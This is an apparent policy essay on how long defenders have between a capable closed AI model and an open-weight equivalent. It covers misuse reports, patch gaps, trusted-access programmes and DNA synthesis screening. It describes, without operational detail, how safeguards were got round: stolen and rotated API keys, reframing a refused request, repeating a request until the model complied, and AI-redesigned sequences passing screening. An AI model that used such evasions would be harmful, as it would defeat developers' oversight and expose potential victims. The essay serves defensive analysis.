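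Still, serious attackers do use monitored services. GTG-1002 and the Russian espionage group both used Claude despite having obvious reasons to hide. Cost is one explanation, since Google considers the price of good models and computing power a main barrier for attackers. Many avoid paying by stealing other people's access. The French-speaking activist worked for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model.

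Stolen keys make misuse harder for the developer to detect, because it appears under the legitimate customer's name. The activist's software rotated between keys so that its traffic blended in with that of the keys' owners. But Anthropic could still see the requests, which it couldn't have if the activist had run an open model.

Attackers who use open models for some of their work may also use a closed one for the rest. In February 2026 OpenAI described an influence operation linked to Chinese law enforcement. ChatGPT had refused to help plan a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister, but the user later asked it to polish status reports about the same campaign. According to Infobae's *OpenAI revela los usos indebidos de ChatGPT* (2026), the wider effort involved hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and other models including DeepSeek and Qwen. It isn't clear whether the operators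 ran those models themselves. Either way, the user's activity on ChatGPT exposed an operation that did some of its work with other models.

As open models improve, attackers will have less reason to use closed services, so I expect developers' reports to become less representative as the lag shrinks, though none of the reports measures this.

### What developers publish and who acts on it

Developers choose which cases to describe, except where the law requires them to report. Anthropic says it picked its most notable and novel cases and that they aren't typical of misuse. Developers also have commercial reasons to publish stories in which their models are powerful and their safeguards eventually work. They can't report attacks they never noticed.

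Even the logs of a real attack need checking against other evidence. OpenAI found that the Iranian operators' internal reports used misleading calculations to exaggerate their success. Anthropic says that it can't see influence operations once they go live, so it relies on outside research to find out whether anyone saw the material.

Public reports can also arrive too late. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* dates Anthropic's latest report to 10 September 2026, so the public may have waited about nine months to learn of a December 2025 case. That is longer than the open-weight lag in hacking ability. Anthropic shared some information privately with authorities and other companies, which may have been much faster, but a small business or hospital that didn't receive it would have had to wait for the public report.

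Someone then has to act on the warning. Most of the attacks in Anthropic's report relied on weaknesses that defenders already knew about, such as stolen passwords and outdated software, and Google's chief threat analyst made the same point in November. The reports give defenders another reason to fix these weaknesses sooner, but not the staff or money to do it.

Some warnings lead to action. Google found an attacker with an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. It believes the attacker developed the exploit with AI and planned to use it widely, and thinks its discovery may have prevented the attack. Guru and colleagues used their findings to update Claude's classifiers and shared results with Verizon for its annual report on data breaches. The shared results can help defenders against attackers who use any model, whereas the classifiers only protect against those who use Claude.

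### The cost to privacy

Classifiers have to process honest users' requests to detect misuse. Detecting campaigns like GTG-1002 is more intrusive, because it requires keeping records and combining them. Each job in that campaign looked harmless, and the developer had to connect many of them to see the attack. Real security testers send the same kinds of requests as attackers who impersonate them, so investigators may read confidential details about the weaknesses of a tester's client.

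Automated summaries can let human investigators read less of users' conversations, but the software still has to process them. A law firm that finds this unacceptable can run an open model on its own machines. The privacy that protects the firm's clients would protect an attacker just as well, so a developer can't offer both complete privacy and this kind of early warning.

### Observed misuse and capability tests

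Capability tests, which developers and government institutes often run before a model's release, show what a model can do under chosen conditions, while threat reports show what people tried to do with it against real targets and with safeguards in the way. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, it got past the model's occasional refusals by repeating the request a few times. This shows that the refusals were weak, but not whether any criminal has gotten past them.

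Test results and observed misuse can point to different priorities. Tests often focus on whether a model can find flaws and build exploits, whereas Anthropic thinks the greater danger is that AI speeds up every stage of an attack. In Guru and colleagues' sample, 69% of the accounts used Claude to develop tools, mostly malware, and far fewer used it inside a victim's network. A defender who looked only at test scores could miss how much of the misuse happens before a break-in.

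Tests, unlike threat reports, can give warning before anyone has misused a model. This matters most for models that few people can use, such as Mythos Preview, because there is little misuse to observe. For rare and catastrophic dangers such as engineered pathogens, a warning after the first observed case would come too late, so defenders have to rely on tests and uplift trials.

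## What defenders can do during the delay

Once defenders know that a dangerous capability is coming, they can prepare in many ways that don't involve the AI model. For example, masks and vaccines are some of the most useful defences against an engineered virus. Other defences, mostly in computer security, work much better with a model as strong as the one defenders are worried about.

### Avoidance, defence and remedy

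Bernardi and colleagues describe harm from AI as a chain of five stages: someone develops a capability, the capability spreads to more users, somebody uses it harmfully, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to a wider impact. They call measures that act on development or spread "capability-modifying" and measures that act later "adaptation". They divide adaptation into avoidance (making harmful use harder or less attractive), defence (stopping it from succeeding) and remedy (limiting the damage when it succeeds).

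Their main example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends emails tailored to particular people to trick them into giving up access:

| Stage | What happens | What could reduce the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A developer trains a model that writes convincing personal emails | Train the model to refuse such requests |
| Spread | Criminals get access to the model | Offer it only through a service, and ban abusers |
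| Use | A criminal targets the staff of an arms manufacturer | Avoidance: make staff contact details hard to find, and punish this kind of fraud |
| Initial harm | The criminal gets into the company's secret files | Defence: train staff, warn them of suspicious emails, and require a colleague's approval to open the most sensitive files |
| Impact | A foreign government buys the files and copies a weapon | Remedy: plant false documents among the real ones, and give engineers with the necessary know-how less reason to work for that government |

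For ordinary financial fraud, the companion essay *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* suggests insurance or compensation for the victims.

A company can start on the avoidance, defence and remedy measures before an open release, and they still work after it.

Bernardi and colleagues offer these measures as illustrations and make no claim about how well they work. Their historical examples also took much longer than a lag of a few months. Societies took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. The companion essay notes that road deaths began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing, and credits seatbelts, airbags, speed limits and new attitudes to drink-driving.

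### From a software flaw to an installed fix

Much of the work in computer security is removing flaws before attackers can use them. Someone has to find the flaw, check that it is real, tell the software's maintainers, and write and test a fix. Then every organisation that runs the software has to install the fix.

AI models are already useful for finding flaws, though the results depend heavily on the software around the model. In the Semgrep test of one common class of flaw, which SC Media reported, no Claude model scored above 37% in Anthropic's coding agent. In a program Semgrep built to point models at the exposed parts of the code, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 53% and GPT-5.5 scored 61%. The score combines the share of reports that are correct with the share of real flaws the model finds. If those two shares were equal, GPT-5.5 would have missed about four in ten flaws, and about four in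 ten of its reports would have been false. Semgrep cautioned that this was a single run on one dataset.

Somebody has to check the vulnerability reports, and the most convincing check is to build a working exploit. A stronger closed model probably helps most with this step, because open models are further behind at building exploits than at finding flaws. A model that can tell which flaws are exploitable saves maintainers from reading hundreds of reports that don't describe an exploitable flaw.

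Disclosure depends more on people. Defenders normally report a flaw privately so that the maintainers can fix it before attackers learn of it. In a large company it may not be obvious who is responsible for a piece of code, so *Daybreak*, the page for OpenAI's security programme, includes assigning each flaw to an owner as a separate step between confirming the flaw and fixing it. Much of the world's software also relies on open-source projects run by small teams with little time or money, and many unchecked reports could make their work harder.

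OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits run a project called Patch the Planet to help such teams. By November 2026 it covered 65 open-source projects, with these results:

- The project had identified 1,885 issues.
- It had produced 661 fixes, about 35% of the number of issues.
- Maintainers had accepted 458 fixes, about 69% of those produced and 24% of the number of issues.

OpenAI reported these figures itself. The project didn't necessarily fail on the other 76%, since some issues may turn out to be false or duplicates, some may share a fix, and others may still be in progress. But the figures do show that the number of flaws found is a poor measure of how much safer anyone is, and even an accepted fix protects only the people who install it.

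Better models help least with installing fixes. A model can test a fix and prepare the update, but a hospital may have to check that the update works with its medical equipment and find a time to take the system offline. Publishing a fix can also help attackers, since Google found that AI agents can work out the flaw from the update. If AI helps maintainers publish more fixes but organisations don't install them any faster, some organisations could be in more danger than before.

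Some defences reduce the harm from unfixed flaws. Bernardi and colleagues suggest backup power for hospitals and practice drills for restarting the electricity grid. Toner proposes a large programme to teach infrastructure operators about AI-driven attacks and help them change their security practices, as well as plans for recovering from an economy-wide attack. Srinivas Mukkamala, head of the security company Securin, told SC Media that governments should test power grids, hospitals and their own networks the way an attacker would. A stronger model would help with those tests but isn't needed for measures such as backup power.

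### How trusted access works

When a developer makes its public model refuse to build exploits, defenders can't use it to check flaws either. Trusted access programmes relax the refusals for vetted users. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. OpenAI wants to admit more people. It said in an earlier statement, quoted by CyberScoop, that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

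By August 2026 Daybreak had two tiers. Daybreak Blue offered GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards adjusted for authorised security work. Daybreak Red offered specialised models for riskier work, including GPT-5.6-Cyber. General models often refuse requests to research flaws and build exploits, but GPT-5.6-Cyber accepts them, according to Morris in *Daybreak Blue and Red Give Defenders New Access to Frontier AI*.

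Fras explains in *Part 1 OpenAI Daybreak Explained* that different users get access in different ways. Individuals who verify their identity get fewer refusals for legitimate work. Organisations can apply for access across an approved internal workspace, and security companies can apply to become partners and use the models in their products or services.

The partner route is meant to reach organisations with no AI specialists of their own. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists IBM, PwC, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks among the partners. A partner and its customer agree which systems to test, and the partner runs the model and reviews the findings. The customer gets the results but not access to the model. Depending on the work, OpenAI may also require identity checks, logging, monitoring and human oversight.

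GTG-1002's operators posed as security testers, which is harder when the developer checks identities and limits which systems a tester may attack. Identity checks won't stop somebody who steals an approved user's account, so the developer still has to watch for unusual activity. Wider access gives more defenders the model but also creates more accounts to steal.

Price can also keep defenders out. In September 2026 OpenAI promised $1 billion of subsidised access, training and technical support over six months, as Mboizi (2026) reports in *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands*. State and local governments, infrastructure operators, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers can apply. This should help them find flaws, but a small bank with nobody free to install fixes will probably still lack the staff to do it.

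Vetting gives defenders an advantage only until an equally capable open model appears, because attackers can then use that model without being vetted. The subsidies and expert help would still be useful after that.

### What could be built against biological attacks

An attacker who learns from a model how to make a virus still has to obtain the materials and make it in a laboratory. Synthetic DNA is an obvious place to intervene. Scientists have known for over two decades that they can rebuild viruses from it, as The Decoder notes in *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. A researcher can order the DNA from a manufacturer or print it in the laboratory on a benchtop synthesiser.

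Many companies therefore screen their orders. In *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack explains that companies like his compare the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If they find a match, they investigate the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Bernardi and colleagues' term for this is avoidance, and it applies equally whether an attacker used an open model, a closed one or a textbook.

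Screening for similarity to known threats can miss a sequence that AI has redesigned to look different while keeping its function. In October 2025, researchers reported that some AI-redesigned protein sequences could get past screening software. They tested this only on computers and didn't show that the designs would be dangerous. According to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*, screening companies had already shipped fixes by the time the study was published. This is a small example of an adaptation buffer that worked, partly because a few companies could fix the problem with a software update. Fixing a problem that required new laboratories or factories would have taken far longer.

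If an attacker gets past the screening, other defences can limit the outbreak. Toner, who says she isn't a biosecurity expert and offers her list as a sketch, suggests several:

- Disease surveillance could detect an outbreak while few people are infected, so that the response starts sooner.
- Protective equipment such as masks can work against a pathogen nobody has identified yet, so governments can stockpile it without knowing what the attack will be.
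- Most vaccines are made for a particular pathogen, but a universal flu vaccine or broad-spectrum antivirals could work against many. Governments can also build the capacity to produce new vaccines and treatments quickly.

AI may help with some of this. Homeland Security Newswire lists a Wired report on Radical Numerics, a startup that says its model can identify natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection. But most of the work is ordinary public health, which would also help in a natural pandemic, so the money isn't wasted if no attack comes.

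### The state of synthesis screening in 2026

The United States now has a mandatory screening policy, but it covers only research with federal funding. The government first issued voluntary guidance in 2010. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), one executive order made the guidance a condition of funding, and another revoked that requirement in mid-2025. The government's page on the older rules, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, said to wait for a revision or replacement.

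The uncertainty lasted well over a year. A stricter part of the old framework was due to take effect on 13 October 2026. It required companies to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they don't resemble a listed threat. Eleven days before that, Ram (2026) pointed out in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the promised guidance on how to do this hadn't appeared.

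The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains the main rules. Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers from certified suppliers. A certified supplier must:

- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA and RNA, with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)
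- verify its customers
- report flagged orders, and keep records for at least eight years.

A benchtop synthesiser must not run any job that a verified screening program hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. NIST will test suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them, whereas suppliers previously vouched for themselves. A researcher's institution can lose its funding immediately for a violation and be ineligible for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

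Its biggest gap is that it doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. A supplier with both federally funded and private customers may screen everyone, but one that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening. This matters a lot because AI is supposed to increase the threat from novices working alone, who are unlikely to have federal grants.

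In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, 王 (2026) reports other gaps that biosecurity experts have pointed out. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warned that an attacker could order many fragments shorter than 50 units from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy applies only in the United States and doesn't cover benchtop machines already in use or other ways of modifying DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly.

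Congress could extend screening to every supplier of synthetic DNA. The National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) describes a bill introduced in January 2026 that would have the Commerce Department require all gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to pass such a law that session. DNA manufacturers also signed, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). They have a commercial reason to support the law as well as a safety one, since companies that screen can lose orders to companies that don't. In mid-November, NTI was still urging Congress to combine the Senate bill with a House one and pass the result early in its next term.

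The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are also working on synthesis screening. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) reviews their efforts and suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American requirements to keep access to the American market. Even optimistic plans take years. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets a 2030 goal of having more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers, and 90% correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

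### Defences that need the model and defences that need a warning

The length of the lag matters most for defences that use the frontier model itself, such as searching code for flaws that weaker models can't find. Other defences, such as stockpiling masks, screening DNA orders and installing backup power, can begin as soon as there is good reason to think the danger is coming.

Suppose forecasters predict a capability two years before any model has it, defenders get access to the first closed model on its release, and an open equivalent follows five months later. Defenders then have 29 months to build a stockpile but only five to search code with the new model. If the lag shrank to three months, the stockpilers would lose about 7% of their time and the code searchers 40%. Stockpiling would benefit much more than code search from better forecasts, but less from early access to the model.

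Defenders who act on a forecast accept that it may be wrong or early. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer for novices making known pathogens had already begun. A later analysis by the research organisations SecureBio and RAND, listed by Homeland Security Newswire, examined why language models failed to help novices in a 2025 laboratory study and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. This is some evidence that the danger was further off than Toner thought. But if bad advice helped hold the novices back, better models could remove that obstacle.

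A long warning doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. For synthetic DNA, governments have had more than 20 years of warning, a screening method exists, and much of the industry wants screening to be compulsory. American law still doesn't require a private supplier to screen a private customer's order. A longer open-weight lag would probably have made little difference.

### Can defenders rely on having the newer model?

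Some people argue that defenders don't need a buffer because they can always use a better model than attackers have. Toner has heard claims that GPT-6-level defences will stop GPT-5-level hackers, or that Claude 5 will help develop vaccines against viruses engineered with Claude 4. She thinks this can work to some extent in some cases, and sees it as one part of using the adaptation buffer well. Bernardi and colleagues also suggest that frontier models could find and fix flaws faster than widely available models can exploit them.

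The argument is strongest for software, because defenders can search the same code as attackers, and search it first. In AISI and CAISI's Chrome tests, the best closed models could take control through flaws that Kimi K3 couldn't exploit in this way, so a defender with those models could have confirmed and fixed them first. But an old model is still good enough to attack a hospital that hasn't installed last year's fixes. A vaccine designed by a highly capable model still has to go through trials and manufacture, and people have to take it. The argument also requires that the best model is closed and that defenders have access to it, but many of the most vulnerable organisations currently don't.

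## Comparing the delay with the time defenders need

Whether a defence is ready before the open model arrives depends on two lengths of time. Let L be the lag, and let T be the time defenders need to recognise a threat, build a defence and deploy it. If both clocks start when the closed model comes out, people face the new capability without the defence for a period of

max(0, T − L)

If L is five months, this exposure is zero when T is three months and seven months when T is twelve. Commey's formula gives the chance that protection arrives first, while this one gives the length of the exposure when it doesn't.

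Defenders don't always start preparing when the closed model is released. If they act on a forecast F months before the release, they reduce the exposure to max(0, T − F − L). Bernardi and colleagues distinguish proactive adaptation, which anticipates a risk, from reactive adaptation, which responds to harm as it appears. If defenders wait until someone has used the open model to cause harm, the exposure lasts at least T, however long the lag was.

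For a lone attacker who can't afford to run the first open equivalent, L may last until a cheaper one comes out. GLM-5.3-flash is a cheaper version of GLM-5.3, and the blogger jyn estimates that it runs on hardware costing $5,000 to $15,000. jyn guesses that it is about as good at hacking as the full model or slightly worse, but has no test results for it.

### How long defences take

Firefox is close to the best case for defenders. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* found that, for a set of Firefox security fixes, the median time between a fix becoming public and the release that contained it was 19 days. The browser then downloads the update automatically, and the user only has to restart it. For the software that companies run, Anthropic says repairs typically take "many weeks or months".

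People who report serious flaws customarily give the vendor up to 90 days to ship a fix before making the flaw public, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. If the lag is four to seven months, as AISI estimated for hacking, a vendor that uses all 90 days leaves its customers one to four months to install the fix, even if somebody found the flaw on the first day of the lag.

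The security expert Himanshu Anand thinks the 90-day custom no longer works. It is based partly on the assumption that the person who reports a flaw is probably the only one who has found it. That seems less likely when many people can run similar models over the same code.

Industrial equipment probably takes even longer to patch, though measured times are scarce. jyn points out that updating critical systems often requires an in-person visit or a carefully staged rollout, and that a fixed Linux kernel doesn't help a power grid that runs Windows Server 2012. Finding the flaws may be easier than fixing them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) quotes the chief AI officer of Dragos, an industrial security company, on a test with a mock power plant. With almost no instructions, an AI model found two previously unknown flaws in software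 that manages data for protective relays, the devices that tell circuit breakers when to trip.

Government rules take longer than software fixes. The American policy on DNA screening came out 15 months late and takes full effect about 11 months after that, or about 26 months after its original deadline. A rule for private customers would take even longer, since Congress still hasn't passed one.

Covid-19 vaccines arrived exceptionally fast. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Britain began vaccinating the public that December, about 11 months later. A year after that, most people in low-income countries still hadn't had a dose.

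| Defence | What the time covers | Time | Compared with a lag of 4 to 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox update | Public fix to release | 19 days (median) | Much shorter |
| Software fix | Private report to fix | Up to 90 days, by custom | Shorter, but takes up much of the lag |
| Repairs to company software | Dealing with a known flaw | "Many weeks or months" | Could be shorter or longer |
| Repairs to industrial equipment | Installing a fix | No measured figure | Probably longer for many systems |
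| US policy on DNA screening | Original deadline to full effect | About 26 months | Much longer |
| Covid-19 vaccine | Published genome to first public vaccinations in Britain | About 11 months | Longer |

Most of these times cover only part of T. The 19 days for Firefox, for example, don't include finding the flaw or writing the fix. The times for software steps that follow one another add up, so even a well-run vendor may need most of the lag.

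Because most vaccines are specific to one pathogen, the 11 months for a vaccine against an engineered virus would start with the outbreak, and none of the lag would count towards them. Preparation during the lag could still shorten T.

### Protection as a share

Some organisations install a fix within hours and others never do, so no single value of T applies to all of them. A more accurate measure is the share of systems that have the protection on the day the open model appears.

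Here is an example with invented numbers. A developer releases a closed model on day 0, and 1,000 systems contain a flaw that the model can find and exploit:

- Day 30: a defender uses the model to find the flaw.
- Day 90: the vendor publishes a fix.
- Day 120: half of the systems have the fix.
- Day 145: an open model with the same ability appears.
- Day 300: nine tenths of the systems have the fix.

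Suppose systems install the fix at a steady rate between these dates. By day 145, about 56% have it and 444 are still unprotected. If T were the time for 90% of systems to install the fix, the simple formula would correctly give an exposure of 155 days, but it would not account for the 556 systems already protected by day 145 or the 100 still unprotected on day 300.

Changing the date of the open model, with everything else the same, gives these results:

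| Open model appears | Systems with the fix | Systems without it |
|---|---|---|
| Day 85 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Day 145 | 556 | 444 |
| Day 205 | 689 | 311 |
| Day 300 | 900 | 100 |

Shortening the lag by 60 days does much more harm here than lengthening it by 60 days does good. If the open model appears on day 85, no system is protected because the fix doesn't exist yet. If it appears on day 205, the extra two months let defenders protect another 133 systems.

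Exposure depends on how long systems stay unprotected as well as how many are unprotected on a given date. Total exposure is the sum of the number of unprotected systems on each day after the open model appears. If the model appears on day 145, the total through day 300 is about 42,200 system-days, compared with about 19,500 if it appears on day 205. The extra two months cut exposure by more than half, even though they bring the fix to only 13% more of the systems.

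A share can still be misleading, because some systems matter more than others. If the last tenth includes a regional power grid, 90% coverage still leaves a serious risk. The problem is even worse for DNA screening, since an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen. Raising the share of suppliers that screen from 50% to 90% would make such a supplier harder to find, but it might not stop a determined attacker. With vaccines, the share can understate the protection, because a vaccine that reduces transmission also gives some protection to people who don't take it.

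### Epoch's study of the patch gap

In the example, the fix that the vendor publishes on day 90 protects the systems that install it but may put the others in more danger, because attackers can study the fix to learn about the flaw. Security researchers call the time between a fix becoming public and reaching users the patch gap.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment on the patch gap in Firefox, the time between Mozilla publishing a security fix in the source code and shipping the version that contains it. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) reports that Mozilla labels these fixes as ordinary improvements and gives no details of the flaws. To test whether an open model could find and exploit the flaws anyway, Epoch gave GLM-5.3 only the information that was public when each version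 came out.

The model produced a working attack on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. A user only had to open a web page for the attacker to get a file from the user's computer, and the same access could have exposed saved passwords. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. Epoch allowed the model up to 48 hours, and the fastest attempt took 12. No provider's safeguards stopped it, although Epoch had presented the task as a security exercise.

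A closed model had done something similar earlier in the year. *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (Axios, 8 June 2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview built 8 working exploits from 18 Firefox security fixes that Anthropic had given it. The tests differ too much to give a precise lag, but the two reports were less than five months apart.

Mozilla used that time to speed up Firefox's updates. It had already moved small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule when Anthropic published its study, and *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) reports a faster release cycle since September. Epoch's attacks still succeeded because the updates were more than two days apart.

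Suppose the patch gap fell from 19 days to 7, and an attacker needs 2 days to build an exploit. Each fix would then leave users exposed for 5 days instead of 17. Mozilla could eliminate the exposure only by shipping fixes within two days of publishing them, or by keeping them private until they were ready to ship. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private, and also suggest moving them from test versions to the public release more quickly.

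Mozilla already restricts access to reports of fixed flaws until most users have updated, and withholds some of the tests that would reveal how to trigger a flaw. Thomas's *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps* describes a further plan, which Mozilla announced on 29 October. An attacker often has to get through several layers of Firefox's defences, so Mozilla wants to avoid periods when fixes for different layers are public but not yet widely installed. An attacker who works out one flaw from its fix would then have fewer clues to flaws in other layers.

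Epoch's result is strong evidence that an open model can exploit a patch gap, but weaker evidence about how often attackers will succeed:

- The $1,000 is the cost of one attack once everything is set up. Epoch spent over $100,000 on the Firefox research in total, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment. A criminal might not need all of that, but would need some of it.
- The six successes aren't fully independent. The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on an unpublished flaw, which Epoch reported to Mozilla. Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October, so later attacks should be harder.
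- Epoch spent about as much on Google Chrome and didn't break into it. It doesn't take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a more capable open model might succeed.

The result from Ament and colleagues shows that once the open model is available, the lag L is zero for any flaw that a vendor fixes after that date. Users' safety then depends on whether they install the fix before attackers can exploit the flaw, and a company that takes months to install fixes will be exposed for nearly all of that time. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall.

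Some attackers are already this fast. Digital Today, citing Google's *M-Trends 2026*, reports that attackers exploited a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after its disclosure, and a flaw in a program called Marimo less than ten hours after disclosure. Neither case shows that AI wrote the exploit, but a company that updates its software monthly would have been too late for both.

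### Several capabilities at once

So far the comparison has involved one capability and one defence. But new models keep appearing, and some bring new dangers before defenders have dealt with the old ones. If a new dangerous capability appears every two months and each adaptation takes twelve, six adaptations are under way at any time:

12 months / 2 months per capability = 6

With a lag of five months, society finishes each adaptation seven months after an open model has the capability. On average, it is therefore unprepared for 3.5 openly available capabilities at any given time. If the lag grew to seven months, that number would fall to 2.5.

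This calculation assumes that defenders can handle six adaptations as quickly as one. Suppose they have enough staff for only three at a time and finish three a year. Six new ones arrive each year, so the backlog grows by three every year. A longer lag would delay the harm from each capability, but the backlog would keep growing at the same rate. Toner worries about several misuse threats arriving within a few years. Limited staff are one reason that could be worse than facing the same threats one after another.

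Mozilla, for example, fixed 22 security flaws in Firefox that Claude Opus 4.6 had helped to find, and then 271 more that an early version of Mythos Preview had found, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. In November, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 more that Mozilla classed as high severity. Mozilla has fixed many of these, but each new model found more flaws for it to fix.

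It isn't clear how long this will continue. Mozilla argues that AI makes flaws easy to find, so attackers lose the advantage of being able to spend months looking for just one. It says defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". If the number of serious flaws is limited and Mozilla introduces few new ones, later models should eventually find fewer. The 81 flaws show that Firefox hadn't reached that point by November. The counts can't show whether it is getting closer, because the 81 include only high-severity flaws.

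Most software also has fewer people working on it than Firefox. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many servers use. Maintainers of large Linux-based systems may have to decide which of the resulting fixes to install first. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that the bottleneck is now verifying, disclosing and patching flaws. jyn agrees, and expects the main risk under current policies to be a backlog of warnings that nobody sorts or acts on.

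Adaptations can share some of their work, which makes the comparison less unfavorable to defenders. An automatic update system helps with every later flaw, and disease surveillance helps with every later pathogen. Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" for society's capacity to adapt, as opposed to any particular adaptation. In the formula, resilience lowers T for threats that nobody has identified yet. Most of jyn's proposals would build resilience. They include flexible grants for security staff, deadlines for fixing flaws with federal money to meet them, and regular measurement of how long a fix takes to reach users.

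### When a longer lag helps

Extra time is most valuable when a defence is spreading quickly. In the invented example, about 17 more systems get the fix each day between day 90 and day 120, but only about two a day after that. If an open model were due on day 90, delaying it by a month would let half of the systems get the fix first. A month's delay from day 200 would protect only about 67 more systems.

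A month's delay helps a great deal with software that updates itself, if the fix is nearly ready. It may help hospitals and power companies less, because they install fixes more slowly. Money to speed up installation might do them more good than a somewhat longer lag.

When T is much longer than L, a longer lag makes little proportional difference. If a screening rule takes 26 months from the closed model's release, extending the lag from five months to seven reduces the exposure from 21 months to 19, or by about 10%. Each additional month of lag still removes a month of exposure while T exceeds L, and if a single attack could kill thousands of people, even two fewer months of exposure are worth having. Issuing the American policy on time would have removed 15 months.

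A longer lag can also make no difference. A defence may already reach everyone before the open model appears. Attackers may be able to get the same capability from a closed model, for example with stolen API keys. Or nobody may start work on a defence until after an attack.

Defenders might also respond to a longer lag by working more slowly. The formula treats T as fixed, but a company that expects the open model in October may schedule its repairs for September, and if the release moves to December, the company may delay the repairs too. The extra two months would then postpone the danger without reducing the exposure that follows. A deadline based on when somebody found the flaw, as jyn proposes, would avoid this because it doesn't depend on when the open model is released.

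## A test case: Claude Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

In 2026 Anthropic tried to use the lag for defence. It announced Claude Mythos Preview in April and gave it only to selected organisations, so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. Less than five months later, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which built exploits almost as often as Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic also published running totals of the flaws it had found and reported, which provide unusually good evidence of what defenders did with the time.

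### From 7 April to 28 August

*Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) dates the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview to 7 April 2026. That day, Anthropic withheld the model from commercial release and launched Project Glasswing to give defenders access. About 50 organisations took part at first, most of which build or maintain software that many others depend on.

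On 2 June Anthropic said it was adding about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water, healthcare and hardware. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new partners had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, so some probably started later than June.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights, saying the model had become better at hacking than expected. Meanwhile, selected security partners could use it in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3*.

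The interval from 7 April to 28 August is 143 days, or about 4.7 months. The organisations that joined in June had the model for at most 87 of those days, and everyone else had 143 days of warning but no access to it. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of Mythos's class within six to twelve months. If GLM-5.3 counts as one, the first open model of that class arrived less than three months later.

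Unlike most closed models, Mythos Preview wasn't on general sale, so an attacker couldn't buy access to it during the 143-day lag.

### What the partners found

By 22 May, 45 days after the launch, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that several partners were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, of which it rated 400 high or critical.

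Anthropic gave no total for how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed. It said that publishing details before users had installed the fixes would put those users at risk. Among the partners, Mozilla fixed the 271 flaws it found in Firefox. Palo Alto Networks put out a release with over five times its usual number of patches, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before.

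In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the programme a fantastic PR move, denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures they couldn't check.

Anthropic's partial answer is a public ledger. For each flaw it has reported or plans to report, it publishes a hash, a string of characters computed from the details of the flaw. When Anthropic later releases the details, anyone can recompute the hash to check that they haven't changed. A match is good evidence that Anthropic had recorded the flaw by the time it published the hash, but it doesn't show that the flaw is serious or that anyone has fixed it.

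### From found to installed

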